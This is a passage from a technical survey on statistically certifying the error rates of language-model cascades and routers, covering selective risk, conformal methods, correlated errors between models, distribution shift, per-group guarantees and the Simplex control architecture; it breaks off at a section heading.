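This is an average weighted by coverage, so it can't be higher than the largest $r_k$.

Jung and colleagues use this fact to certify their cascade of three judges. They set the first judge's threshold on the full calibration set, remove the examples it accepts, set the second judge's threshold on the rest, and repeat this for the third. Each certificate may fail with probability $\delta/3$. The cascade can exceed the error limit only if at least one judge does, which happens with probability at most $\delta$.

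Certifying the models separately gives a weaker limit than certifying the system as a whole. Suppose the 1,000 requests are a calibration set, both thresholds were fixed in advance, and the designer wants 95% confidence overall. Two separate certificates must then each hold with 97.5% confidence. The table uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to compare three ways of limiting the selective risk of A and B together.

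| What the designer certifies | Errors counted | Limit on selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both models together | 27 of 900 answers | 4.1% |
| Each error contribution, then their sum | 12 and 15 of 1,000 requests | 5.1% |
| Each selective risk, then the larger | 12 of 600 and 15 of 300 answers | 8.1% |

The middle row treats the 90% coverage as known, which is reasonable because coverage can be measured without labels. If the system is finished and labelled requests have passed through all of it, a single count gives the best limit. Separate certificates are worthwhile when different teams maintain the models, when one model will change before the others, or when the designer needs to know which model is breaking the limit.

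### Why a standalone selective risk does not carry over

When used alone, B gets 17 of 880 answers wrong, a selective risk of 1.9%. When placed behind A, the same model with the same threshold gets 15 of 300 wrong, or 5%.

| Requests | B accepts | B gets wrong | B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 600 that A answers | 580 | 2 | 0.3% |
| The 400 that A passes on | 300 | 15 | 5.0% |
| All 1,000 | 880 | 17 | 1.9% |

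A handles most of the requests that are easy for B, and B's good record depended on those requests. A designer who certified B at a 3% error rate from its standalone test would be wrong about its error rate in the system, even with unlimited test data.

The damage has a limit. Let $r$ and $c$ be the model's standalone selective risk and coverage, and $c'$ its coverage behind the router. Then

$$r' = \frac{P(\text{reaches, accepts, wrong})}{P(\text{reaches, accepts})} \le \frac{P(\text{accepts, wrong})}{P(\text{reaches, accepts})} = \frac{r\,c}{c'}.$$

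For B, this limit is $17/300 = 5.7\%$, not far above the actual 5%. B reaches the limit if A passes on every input that B would accept and get wrong. The limit rises as A takes more of the traffic. If A left B only 100 requests to answer, B's selective risk could be as high as 17%, and if A left only 17, it could be 100%.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) proves the same inequality for conformal prediction. Keeping the overall miss rate below 0.5% is enough to keep it below 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The paper also shows that no method can do substantially better for arbitrary groups without assumptions about the data.

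A designer needs protection only for the inputs that a particular router sends to a particular model, not for arbitrary groups, and can sample those inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes the general remedy of calibrating only on examples that pass the same selection as the new input. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) defines the corresponding guarantee as coverage given that the input was selected. In a cascade, this means running A on the calibration inputs, setting aside those it accepts, and certifying B on the rest. If B's threshold is fixed in advance, people need to label only the 300 answers that B gives, but the designer has to run 1,000 requests through A to get them.

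### Freezing the earlier thresholds

A certificate for B's selective risk behind A applies only to the version of A used in the test. Suppose the team later lowers A's threshold, so that A takes another 100 requests, including 80 that B used to answer, one of them wrongly. B now gets 14 wrong out of 220, which raises its selective risk from 5% to 6.4%, although its error contribution falls slightly, from 1.5 to 1.4 points. If the team instead raised A's threshold, B would receive more requests and its error contribution could grow, though never beyond the standalone 1.7 points. A limit on B's standalone contribution therefore still holds after any change to A, while the limits measured behind A need a new test.

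A designer must therefore certify the models in the order they receive tasks. If the designer changes A's threshold, B and every later model must be certified again, whereas a change to B's threshold doesn't affect what A receives.

The designer must also fix the thresholds before anyone looks at the labels used for the later certificates. Otherwise they could try 20 thresholds for A and keep one at which B happens to pass, which is the same mistake as trying many thresholds for a single model. Sun and colleagues avoid this by certifying on data they did not use to set the thresholds.

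Jung and colleagues, by contrast, set all three thresholds on the same 500 examples, and their proof treats the earlier thresholds as fixed. This probably does little harm here. Their search goes from strict thresholds to loose ones and stops at the first failure, so it hasn't used the labels of examples below that point, which are nearly all the examples the next judge receives. A search that used the whole calibration set before choosing a threshold would not have this protection.

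### Conformal Cascade

*Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) sends multiple-choice questions through a series of models and uses each model's conformal prediction set to decide whether to return an answer or try the next model. Each model answers a question 16 times, and an option's score is the share of those answers that did not choose it. The set contains every option that scores at or below a calibrated cut-off, and it misses the correct option of a new question with probability at most $\alpha$. If the set contains exactly one option, the cascade returns it. Otherwise, the question goes to the next model.

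Suppose a model chooses option A ten times, B four times, and C and D once each. Their scores are 0.375, 0.75, 0.94 and 0.94. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves only A, so the cascade returns A. A cut-off of 0.8 leaves A and B, so the cascade passes the question on.

Dou and colleagues prove that with $K$ models,

$$P(\text{a model returns its only option and it is wrong}) \le K\alpha.$$

The proof bounds each model's errors separately and adds the bounds. When a model's set contains only one option, that option is wrong only if the set misses the correct one, which happens on at most a share $\alpha$ of all questions. Routing can't raise that share, so the combined error rate of $K$ models is at most $K\alpha$. With two models, a designer who wants a limit of 5% has to set $\alpha$ to 2.5%.

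Dou and colleagues also give a limit of $\alpha$, without the factor $K$, under an assumption called *selection preservation*. It states that among the questions a model ends up answering, its set omits the correct option at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. This is a claim about selective risk on routed traffic, and they acknowledge that it doesn't follow from the conformal guarantee. B is an example of how it can fail. It accepts and gets wrong only 1.7% of all requests but errs on 5% of those it answers in the system. The assumption can fail even for the first model, since a set with one option may be less likely to contain the correct answer than a set with three.

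Their evidence comes from 72 pairings of four model families with 18 benchmarks, each using a small and a large open model. At $\alpha = 10\%$, the final set missed the correct option on at most 12% of questions in 65 of the pairings, and on 12.2% to 13.8% in the other seven. All these rates are well below the proven limit of 20%, but they combine the questions answered by both models with those that neither accepted, so they can't show whether the assumption holds for either model.

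A low miss rate can also come from sets that rule out almost nothing. On AGI-Eval, a collection of standardised exam questions, the cascade of two Phi models had a miss rate of zero but got 54.3% of its answers wrong. All of those errors came from the fallback, which is used when the last model's set contains several options and returns the one the model chose most often. The theorem doesn't cover that answer. The larger Phi model alone was right 51.0% of the time, compared with 45.7% for the cascade.

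Dou and colleagues also compared Conformal Cascade's accuracy with that of simpler rules, such as deferring when the small model's repeated answers disagree too much. Conformal Cascade was more accurate in 49 pairings, tied in 6 and was less accurate in 17. For each pairing, they used the test questions themselves to pick the best of 15 settings for their method and the best of 12 for the simpler rules. The comparison therefore shows how accurate each approach can be with ideal tuning, which a user wouldn't have.

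### One error budget for several models

CompCRC, the method of Sun and colleagues, starts with a limit $\alpha$ for the whole cascade and divides it into budgets $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K = \alpha$, one for each model's error contribution. It sets the budgets and thresholds on one group of labelled examples, picks one of several candidate designs on a second, and then certifies each model on a further group of its own. For model $k$, it runs the complete cascade on all $n_k$ examples in that group and counts the $m_k$ wrong answers that model $k$ returned. The model passes if

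$$\frac{m_k + 1}{n_k + 1} \le \alpha_k.$$

The cascade goes into use only if every model passes. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback chosen in advance.

This is the test from conformal risk control, applied to thresholds that are already fixed. A similar exchangeability argument shows that the chance of a model passing the test and then getting the next request wrong is at most $\alpha_k$. Adding these bounds across the models gives the bound for the cascade.

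This guarantee holds on average and counts a failed certification as no errors. With 318 examples and a budget of 5%, a model passes if it makes at most 14 errors. A model whose true contribution is 6% would pass about one time in seven, and the system would then run with it over budget. Someone who needs confidence in a particular deployment can replace the test with a Clopper–Pearson bound for each model and add up the failure probabilities.

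Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three open models with 3, 9 and 14 billion parameters on exam questions (MMLU), grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and sentence completion (HellaSwag). Of the overall budget of 45%, 26.3 percentage points went to the cheapest model. The table gives the accuracy of all delivered answers.

| System | MMLU | GSM8K | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCRC | 83.3% | 75.3% | 65.0% |
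| Same models, one certificate for the whole cascade | 82.0% | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Middle model alone | 85.0% | 86.7% | 69.3% |
| Largest model alone | 88.3% | 91.7% | 75.0% |

Each benchmark had 300 test questions, so CompCRC's advantage over the single certificate was two to six questions. The middle model alone was more accurate than CompCRC on all three benchmarks, and cheaper. It erred on 13% to 31% of questions, so it would have met an error budget of 45% without any routing. The smallest error budgets at which CompCRC passed were 35%, 30% and 40%, so the experiments provide no evidence about budgets such as 2% or 5%.

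The MMLU results also cast doubt on whether the certification and test questions were exchangeable. The three models together returned wrong answers to about 40% of the certification questions but only 17% of the test questions. Two random samples of this size from the same source would almost never differ so much. The difference was in the safe direction, but an equally large rise in the error rate would have broken the limit. On the other benchmarks, the two rates agreed closely.

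Separate budgets can also block a cascade that is safe as a whole. At a budget of 25% on GSM8K, the three test statistics added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade failed because the last model returned 11 wrong answers and its budget allowed 10. The first two models had used only about 70% of their budgets. Separate budgets do, however, let the designer see which model to fix.

Sun and colleagues leave fallback answers out of the error count, which mattered little here because the cascade used its fallback for only three GSM8K questions and for none in the other two benchmarks. It would matter more under a strict error limit. A cascade whose models accept almost nothing could meet that limit while returning mostly fallback answers, with no limit on the errors in them. They list controlling both kinds of error together as future work.

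They also ran Conformal Cascade with the same three models on the MMLU test questions. It got 85.0% right, five questions more than CompCRC, at about 18 times the cost, mainly because it samples each model 16 times. Both methods used a setting of 45%, but Conformal Cascade applies it to each model separately, so its limit for three models is 135%, which guarantees nothing because it is above 100%.

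### Why error rates can't be multiplied

None of these results relies on multiplying error rates. Two models that are each wrong 8% of the time are both wrong $0.08 \times 0.08 = 0.64\%$ of the time only if their errors are independent. It is easy to make the same assumption about a cascade without noticing. A passes 40% of requests to B, and B would accept and get wrong 1.7% of all requests. Multiplying these predicts that B will contribute 0.68 percentage points of error, or about seven wrong answers, but it contributes 15.

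The difference is the covariance between A's decision to pass a request on and B's errors. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) shows how this affects a two-model cascade. If the cascade defers a share $d$ of inputs and the models' overall error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, its error rate is

$$(1-d)\,p_1 + d\,p_2 + \text{Cov}(D, W_2) - \text{Cov}(D, W_1),$$

where $D$ is 1 if the first model defers, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ are 1 if the corresponding model is wrong. The first two terms give the error rate of a router that defers at random. Deferring the first model's errors lowers the total, and deferring inputs that the second model also gets wrong raises it again. In practice, the paper reports, the covariance with the larger model's errors is usually much the smaller of the two, so cascades can still beat random routing even when the models share some errors.

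For two models with error rates $p$ and $q$ whose errors have correlation $\rho$,

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = pq + \rho\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}.$$

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this correlation for language models that judge which of two answers is better. On 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. With two error rates of 8%, the formula then gives a 4.8% chance that both models are wrong, instead of the 0.64% expected if their errors were independent. When one of these models is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time. The observed rate of shared errors was 7.7 times the rate expected under independence.

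Some of this correlation may come from errors in the answer key. If one reference label in twenty were wrong and the models otherwise erred independently, the measured correlation would also be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors had only a small effect, but they tested weaker models that were wrong far more often, so a few bad labels mattered less.

Using models from different companies may not make their errors much less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they had the same developer, had the same base architecture, or were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues tested newer models and found a correlation of 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. The correlation between these leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were wrong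 about a third of the time. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below the 93.3% achieved by a majority vote of just GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

Shared errors also limit what a designer gains by adding models. When $n$ models' errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average error rate on a sample varies as much as that of

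$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent models. The ten small judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were equivalent to 2.2. As $n$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6.

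Voting does worst when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

When the models in a cascade make the same errors, the extra calls go to the questions where they help least. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) found that two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best choice of a single model. Bouchard also used simulated confidence scores to test whether longer cascades would do better. When the scores reflected only whether the current model was right, allowing more than two models raised accuracy on four of five benchmarks. When the scores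 also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the gains didn't persist, even though these scores were just as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

A designer can look for models that fail differently before collecting any labels for the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured each pair's shared structure by how much better the pair's responses compressed together than apart, after correcting for length and the characters used. Pairs with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten groups of benchmarks, after accounting for ability and similarity in meaning. The association was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models selected this way gave about a tenth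 fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

A design that depends on two models not failing together still needs a direct test, running both on the same labelled inputs and counting joint failures. Showing with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is no higher than the 0.64% from the multiplication would take 467 inputs with no joint failures. If the true rate were 4.8%, that many inputs would produce about 22.

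## How a valid guarantee stops holding

The certificates described so far cover one router, chosen before anyone saw the test data, with fixed models and requests from an unchanging source. In practice, designers compare many routers and keep the one that looks best, and both the requests and the models change after certification. A certificate also limits only the average rate of wrong answers, so the rate for some groups can be far above the limit.

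### Choosing the cheapest router that passed

Suppose the error limit is 5% and a designer audits six routers on 400 answers each. Five are cheap and have a true error rate of 6%, while the sixth is expensive and has a true rate of 3%. Each cheap router has about a 23% chance of making 20 errors or fewer and passing. If their results are independent, there is about a 73% chance that at least one of the five passes, and the designer then deploys it because it costs less than the safe one. Routers audited on the same requests tend to pass or fail together, which lowers that chance, but it stays above 23%.

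In the study mentioned earlier, Hu and colleagues measured how often this happens on RouterBench, a public benchmark. In each of 20 random splits, they built a set of routers on 20% of the data, audited them on another 20% and tested the chosen router on the remaining 60%. The contracts capped the error rate among answered requests at 30%, 50% or 70% and required coverage of at least 40% or 60%. The table compares several ways of choosing a router. Costs are relative to the first row and come from the tests that minimised average cost.

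| Rule for choosing | Deployed | Broke the contract once deployed | Cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest router that passed the audit | 91.82% | 32.22% | 1.0 |
| Cheapest on a separate sample, then audited | 63.00% | 21.08% | 0.7 |
| Passed with 5 points to spare | 87.72% | 7.25% | 1.4 |
| Passed with 10 points to spare | 86.32% | 1.78% | 2.3 |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 2.4 |
| Pareto Testing | 84.41% | 0.60% | 3.0 |
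| Learn then Test with Holm's correction | 78.38% | 0.12% | 3.2 |

Choosing the router on a separate sample stops the designer from picking whichever one was luckiest in the audit. But the audit still only checks whether the observed rates meet the limits, and a router whose true error rate is exactly at the limit passes about half the time. As a result, 21.08% of deployments still breach the limits. There are also fewer deployments, because there is no second candidate if the chosen router fails the audit.

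MARC-P, the method Hu and colleagues propose, resamples the audit data 1,000 times to estimate the uncertainty in each router's error rate and coverage. A router qualifies only if pessimistic estimates of both meet the contract with another five points to spare. Among the qualifying routers that cost at most 25% more than the cheapest of them, MARC-P picks the one with the largest margin. In 77.11% of cases it replaced the cheapest router that had passed, and in 14.21% it deployed nothing. There is no proof that MARC-P's failure rate will stay low, because it estimates the uncertainty for each router separately and then chooses among them. Learn then Test corrects for the number of candidates, and it had the fewest failures but also fewer deployments and the highest cost.

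A plain margin of ten points did almost as well as MARC-P, but a suitable margin depends on the size of the audit. In a separate test with a five-point margin, the share of all cases that ended in a broken contract fell from 10.73% to 3.16% when the audit grew from 10% to 40% of the data. Large margins were also possible only because the contracts were so loose, since no router can stay ten points below a 5% error limit.

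Some of the broken contracts were minor. When the cheapest passing router failed, it missed its limit by an average of 3.15 points (median 1.94), and some of the smaller misses may be chance variation in the test data. Trained routers also break their contracts. Hu and colleagues built 48 nearest-neighbour routers on ten other datasets, and the cheapest one that passed broke its contract in 334 of 983 deployments. MARC-P failed in 31 of 828 (3.7%), five times its rate on RouterBench, and Learn then Test failed in 2 of 616.

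Many of the failures were of coverage alone. Across all cases, including those with no deployment, the cheapest passing router broke only the coverage requirement in 16.64%, only the error limit in 10.83% and both in 2.15%. This is probably partly because the study counts refused requests as free, so a router that refuses more looks cheaper, and the cheapest router tends to be close to the coverage floor. A certificate for selective risk can't detect a coverage failure, but such failures are easy to prevent because coverage can be measured without labels. With 10,000 unlabelled requests, the standard error of a coverage near 60% is only half a percentage point.

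### What a pool could achieve and what a router achieves

Selection also distorts estimates of how much routing can gain. Shihab and colleagues separate three gains over the best single model. The first is the gain of the oracle described earlier. The second, which can't be larger, is the gain of the best possible rule that sees only the question. The third, which can be negative, is the gain of a trained router on new questions.

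One study tested eight small models on four benchmarks. On the MMLU exam questions, the best single model was right 60.7% of the time and the best router 63.0%, a gain of 2.3 points. At least one model was right on 91.3% of the questions, so an oracle that always picked a correct model when there was one would have gained 30.7 points. Across the four benchmarks, the oracle's gain was between 9.7 and 30.7 points, and the best router achieved 7.5% to 14.4% of it.

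Shihab and colleagues compute an exact confidence interval for the oracle and for every model, dividing the permitted failure probability among them. The lower limit on the oracle's gain over the best single model is the bottom of the oracle's interval minus the highest top among the models' intervals. This limit holds whichever model happened to look best, whereas an ordinary confidence interval computed after picking the best-looking model ignores the luck in that choice. The lower limit was above zero on all four benchmarks, including 18.1 points on MMLU and only 1.6 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The same kind of interval for the best of eleven routing rules included zero on all four. So the models complement each other, but 200 to 300 questions per benchmark were too few to show that any of those rules took advantage of this.

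A choice based on past results can also fail when new requests differ from past ones. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, picked the safest of 44 models on one set of requests and counted its harmful answers on another. When they split the requests at random, the chosen model's rate of harmful answers was about 3 points higher than that of the safest model on the second set. When the second set came from categories missing from the first, the gap was 11.3 points. Trained routers helped little. With smaller groups of models, the router usually sent every request from the new categories to the one model the designer would have picked anyway.

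### New kinds of request

A system can exceed its error limit even when the model is as accurate as before on every kind of request. Suppose a model errs on 2% of the easy requests it answers and 10% of the hard ones. Its selective risk is 4% if a quarter of its answers are to hard requests, and rises to 6% if half are.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on science questions with an error limit of 10% and a confidence level of 95%. They calibrated one threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a mix in which half were hard. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. Even 11% is more than the 5% that the guarantee allows. This is probably because their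 search tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, which the bound doesn't cover, and because each trial measures the error rate on fewer than 600 questions.

Entirely new subjects can do more damage. *RouteNLP* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a cascade for business tasks such as answering customers and extracting contract clauses. It accepted an inadequate answer in 4.2% of cases on familiar material and 8.1% after a change of domain, against a target of 5%. The paper presents the target as a conformal guarantee, but its rule sets the threshold so that 95% of good answers pass. That doesn't limit how many bad answers pass, so even the 4.2% was only a measured result.

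How much accuracy a router loses depends on how much new requests differ from its training data. The router in *LLM Router* lost only 0.74 points of accuracy when it was trained on science and engineering questions and tested on the humanities and social sciences. It lost 11.43 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, when its training data included none of them. Moslem and Kelleher note that studies of routers seldom test for such changes.

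### Changed models, prompts and routers

A company can change a model without changing the name customers use to call it, as *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out. The customer's thresholds then apply to a model that nobody has calibrated. Customers can check for such changes inexpensively by regularly rerunning a fixed set of labelled questions. If an update changes whether the model is right on 1% of questions, a set of 500 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. But some answers vary from run to run even without an update, so the check will also raise false alarms.

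An announced replacement can do just as much harm. In *Route, Communicate, and Reason* (2026), models pass each other numerical representations of text. Replacing one model without adjusting for the new model's scale immediately lowered accuracy by 18 points. The paper fixes this by readjusting only the new model's output, using 64 reference questions. Guo and colleagues, by contrast, replaced the most expensive model for some requests during a pilot and report that the routing adapted without retraining. They give no separate error rate for the period after the change, so its effect on errors is unknown.

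An operator can also raise the error rate by changing the prompt after calibration. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B with one prompt and then asked it to reason step by step. The error rate among answered questions rose from 7.3% to 20.3% on questions from the same benchmark. Recalibrating brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. More formal wording barely changed the error rate.

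Retraining the router has the same effect as changing an earlier model's threshold, so every later model needs a new certificate for its selective risk. The old router's records can also bias the new one. In the running example, a router trained on the recorded error rates of 2% for A and 5% for B would choose A over B even for the requests that A answered, although B makes errors less often on those requests.

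*Lodestar* (2026), which routes requests to balance server load, describes the same circular dependency. Its router retrains regularly on the traffic it has just produced, which narrows the gap each time but never closes it. When errors matter, the designer can also run the other models in the background on a random sample of requests and record their answers without returning them. This requires extra calls and labels, but no user gets an answer from a randomly chosen model.

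### Reweighting old examples

If the mix of requests has changed, a designer can give each old calibration example a weight that reflects how much more common such requests have become:

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}, \qquad \hat r = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,A_i W_i}{\sum_i w(x_i)\,A_i},$$

where $A_i$ is 1 if the model answers example $i$ and $W_i$ is 1 if its answer is wrong. This assumes that the model is as likely to be right on any given request as before, which rules out a changed model. It also assumes that the old examples include every kind of new request, since no weight can make up for a kind that never appeared. Finally, the designer has to estimate the weights, and errors in them carry over to the result.

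Unequal weights also waste data. $n$ weighted examples are worth roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

equally weighted ones. Suppose legal questions made up 1% of 1,000 calibration examples and now make up 20% of requests. Ten examples then carry a fifth of the total weight, and the 1,000 are worth only about 215. The Clopper–Pearson bound doesn't apply to weighted counts either, so the designer needs a different and usually looser bound.

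A modest number of new labels can help more than reweighting old examples. Salem and colleagues took a threshold set for Llama-3.1-8B on the MMLU-Pro benchmark and applied it to easier science questions. The threshold was too strict and let the model answer only 28.8% of them. Reweighting the old examples raised this to 37.8%. Setting a new threshold with 100 labelled science questions raised it to 55.9%, and using 500 raised it to 70.4%. With only 25, no threshold could pass.

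### Thresholds that adapt

Uddin and Bauer suggest adaptive conformal inference for traffic that keeps changing. It adjusts the threshold after each outcome instead of relying on old data. For a model that answers when its confidence is at least $\lambda_t$, a simple version is

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \gamma\,(E_t - \alpha),$$

where $E_t$ is 1 if the model answers request $t$ wrongly and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the error limit and $\gamma$ is a small step size. Each error raises the threshold by almost $\gamma$, and every other request lowers it slightly. Adding up $T$ steps gives

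$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} E_t = \alpha + \frac{\lambda_{T+1} - \lambda_1}{\gamma T}.$$

Confidence can't exceed 1, so if the threshold rises above 1, the model stops answering and makes no errors until the threshold comes down. The threshold therefore never rises above $1 + \gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.01$ and a starting threshold of 0.8, the average error contribution is at most 2.1 points above the limit over the first 1,000 requests and at most 0.21 points above it over the first 10,000.

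This bound holds without any assumption about where the requests come from. But it limits an average over time, so errors can exceed the limit for a week if they are low enough during the rest of the month. It also limits the error contribution rather than the selective risk. Applying the rule requires finding out whether each answer was right before the next request arrives, which few systems can do.

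### Errors that nobody reviews

In a routed system, labels usually come from the person who handles deferred requests, and that person never sees requests in the trusted region. In the running example, the person reviews 100 requests, while the two models answer the other 900 and make 27 of the system's 31 errors. If an update made model A wrong on 60 of its 600 answers instead of 12 but left its confidence unchanged, the person would receive the same 100 requests as before and would not notice the additional errors.

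Random audits fix this by also sending some accepted answers for review. Guo and colleagues did this in their pilot, which handled about 5,000 customer-service requests a day for eight weeks. Two experienced staff members checked 500 randomly chosen responses and judged 91% acceptable, 6.4% marginal and 2.6% unacceptable. The 95% interval for the unacceptable rate runs from 1.4% to 4.4%, which includes the baseline rate of 1.8%, so the audit was too small to show whether routing had made the responses worse. The system's automatic measure gave a violation rate of 4.8%, while the staff judged 9% of responses less than acceptable. The two measures use different standards, and only the audit shows what the customer's own experts think of the answers.

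An audit can sample answers at different rates, provided the designer knows each answer's chance $q_i$ of selection. Counting each error found as $1/q_i$ errors gives an unbiased estimate of the total. A designer might check half of the answers that barely passed the threshold and 2% of the rest. This finds more errors for the same effort when most errors are near the threshold. However, each error found among the other answers counts as 50, so finding one or two changes the estimate a lot.

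An adaptive threshold can use audits in the same way. If reviewers check a random 5% of answers, each error they find counts as 20. The threshold then moves by the right amount on average, but each error found raises it 20 times as far as it would if every answer were checked. A smaller step size prevents these large jumps but makes the system slower to react.

A simpler policy is to recalibrate on a fresh random sample at regular intervals, which assumes that the next period resembles the last. Guo and colleagues recalibrated every week, which kept their measured violation rate just under 5%, though they expected faster-changing settings to need more. But if each weekly certificate has a 5% chance of failing, about 2.6 will fail in a year on average. To be 95% confident that none fails all year, each can have only about a 0.1% chance of failing. For a 5% error limit, the smallest sample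 that can pass then grows from 59 error-free answers to 136, which requires about 7,000 labels a year.

Drift towards caution is harder to notice because fewer answers are wrong. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction*, sending easy requests to expensive models shows up only in costs and in each model's share of the traffic, so a designer should track those figures too.

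### Groups hidden by the average

A system can meet a 5% limit on selective risk even if one group receives 5% of the answers and all of that group's answers are wrong. Refusing doubtful inputs may not help such a group and can make its results worse. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of images and text and the models of the time. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models refused more inputs. When a model for judging whether one sentence follows from another refused half of its inputs, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. In a test of recognising hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

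The models had learned shortcuts. Patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube to drain it, so a model can learn to detect the tube in the X-ray instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may still be undiagnosed, and it can give that wrong answer with high confidence.

Jones and colleagues explain the effect with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence in an answer, counted as positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold $\tau$ removes all answers with margins between $-\tau$ and $\tau$. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1 for the first group and at −0.25 for the second. If the model answers everything, it is right 84% of the time for the first group and 40% for the second. With a threshold of 1, these figures become 96% and 32%. Accuracy falls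 in the second group because the model's more confident answers there are wrong more often than its less confident ones.

Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to be about equally accurate on every group, refusing more inputs improved accuracy for every group. This kind of training requires knowing which group each training example belongs to.

Unequal coverage is a separate harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) notes that a model is often less certain about groups that were rare in its training data. If the same threshold applies to everyone, the model refuses cases from those groups more often. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) examines such uneven refusals in models that interpret images and text together. A designer therefore has to measure both coverage and errors for each group.

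### Guarantees for every group

The direct repair is to set a separate threshold for each group. This also protects against changes in the mix of requests, because if every group's selective risk is within the limit, so is any weighted average of those risks. In the test by Salem and colleagues with extra hard questions, separate thresholds reduced the share of trials above the limit from 47% to zero for Qwen3-4B and from 32% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B. For Gemma-3-4B, whose confidence ranked answers poorly, the share fell only from 15% to 11%.

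Requests were classed as "hard" by the model's own confidence, which makes the groups somewhat artificial. When another model's confidence was used instead, a single threshold failed in 31% to 39% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2% to 7%. With either definition, separate thresholds work only if the system can tell which group a new request belongs to and the error rates within each group stay the same.

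Guaranteeing all groups at once reduces coverage much more. Salem and colleagues also built a hierarchy that tries the most specific certified threshold first, then more general ones until one accepts the question. With no change in the mix of questions, coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B, from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 29.4% to 8.4% for Gemma-3-4B. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the models answered almost nothing under the hierarchy.

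The number of labels needed also grows quickly with the number of groups. With a 5% error limit and 95% confidence for all groups together, 20 groups need at least 117 labeled answers each, with no errors. That is 2,340 in total, compared with 59 for a single overall certificate. If the designer describes people by ten yes-or-no traits and wants a guarantee for every combination, there are 1,024 groups and the minimum is about 199,000 answers. Many of those combinations would be too rare to supply the 194 answers each needs.

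For groups without enough data, the designer can tighten the overall limit instead. A result by Barber and colleagues implies that protecting every group that makes up at least a tenth of the answers requires a limit ten times as strict. The only other option is to defer everyone in the small groups to a person, so that they get no wrong answers from the model but have to wait every time.

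## Switching between models in the middle of a task

In the cases covered so far, a wrong answer to one request doesn't affect the next. But when a controller steers a vehicle, or an agent repairs a program over fifty steps, each action affects the next input. Individually reasonable actions can still lead to a point from which no other model can rescue the task. A router for such work has to consider where an action leads, and a model that takes over has to start from the situation left by the previous model.

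### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers faced this problem first. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) wanted factories to be able to install new control software without stopping production or risking an accident. The standard protection was to run the same program on several computers and follow the majority. Under this scheme, a new program installed on a minority of the computers is outvoted whenever it disagrees with the old one, and a faulty new program installed on the majority brings down the plant.

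Their *Simplex architecture* uses two different controllers instead. An unverified, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified one is the fallback. A decision module acts as the router, choosing between them at every control step.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast, unverified program is allowed to rearrange a list but not change its items. A short verified program then checks whether the list is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow verified program sorts the list instead.

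That works because a sorted list is easy to check. Often nobody can tell whether a motor command is correct, but the decision module can predict the state it would lead to and reject it if the verified controller couldn't recover from there. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its complex flight software should stay within the limits that a simpler controller, based on the older 747's, can handle.

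### Recoverable states and the switching condition

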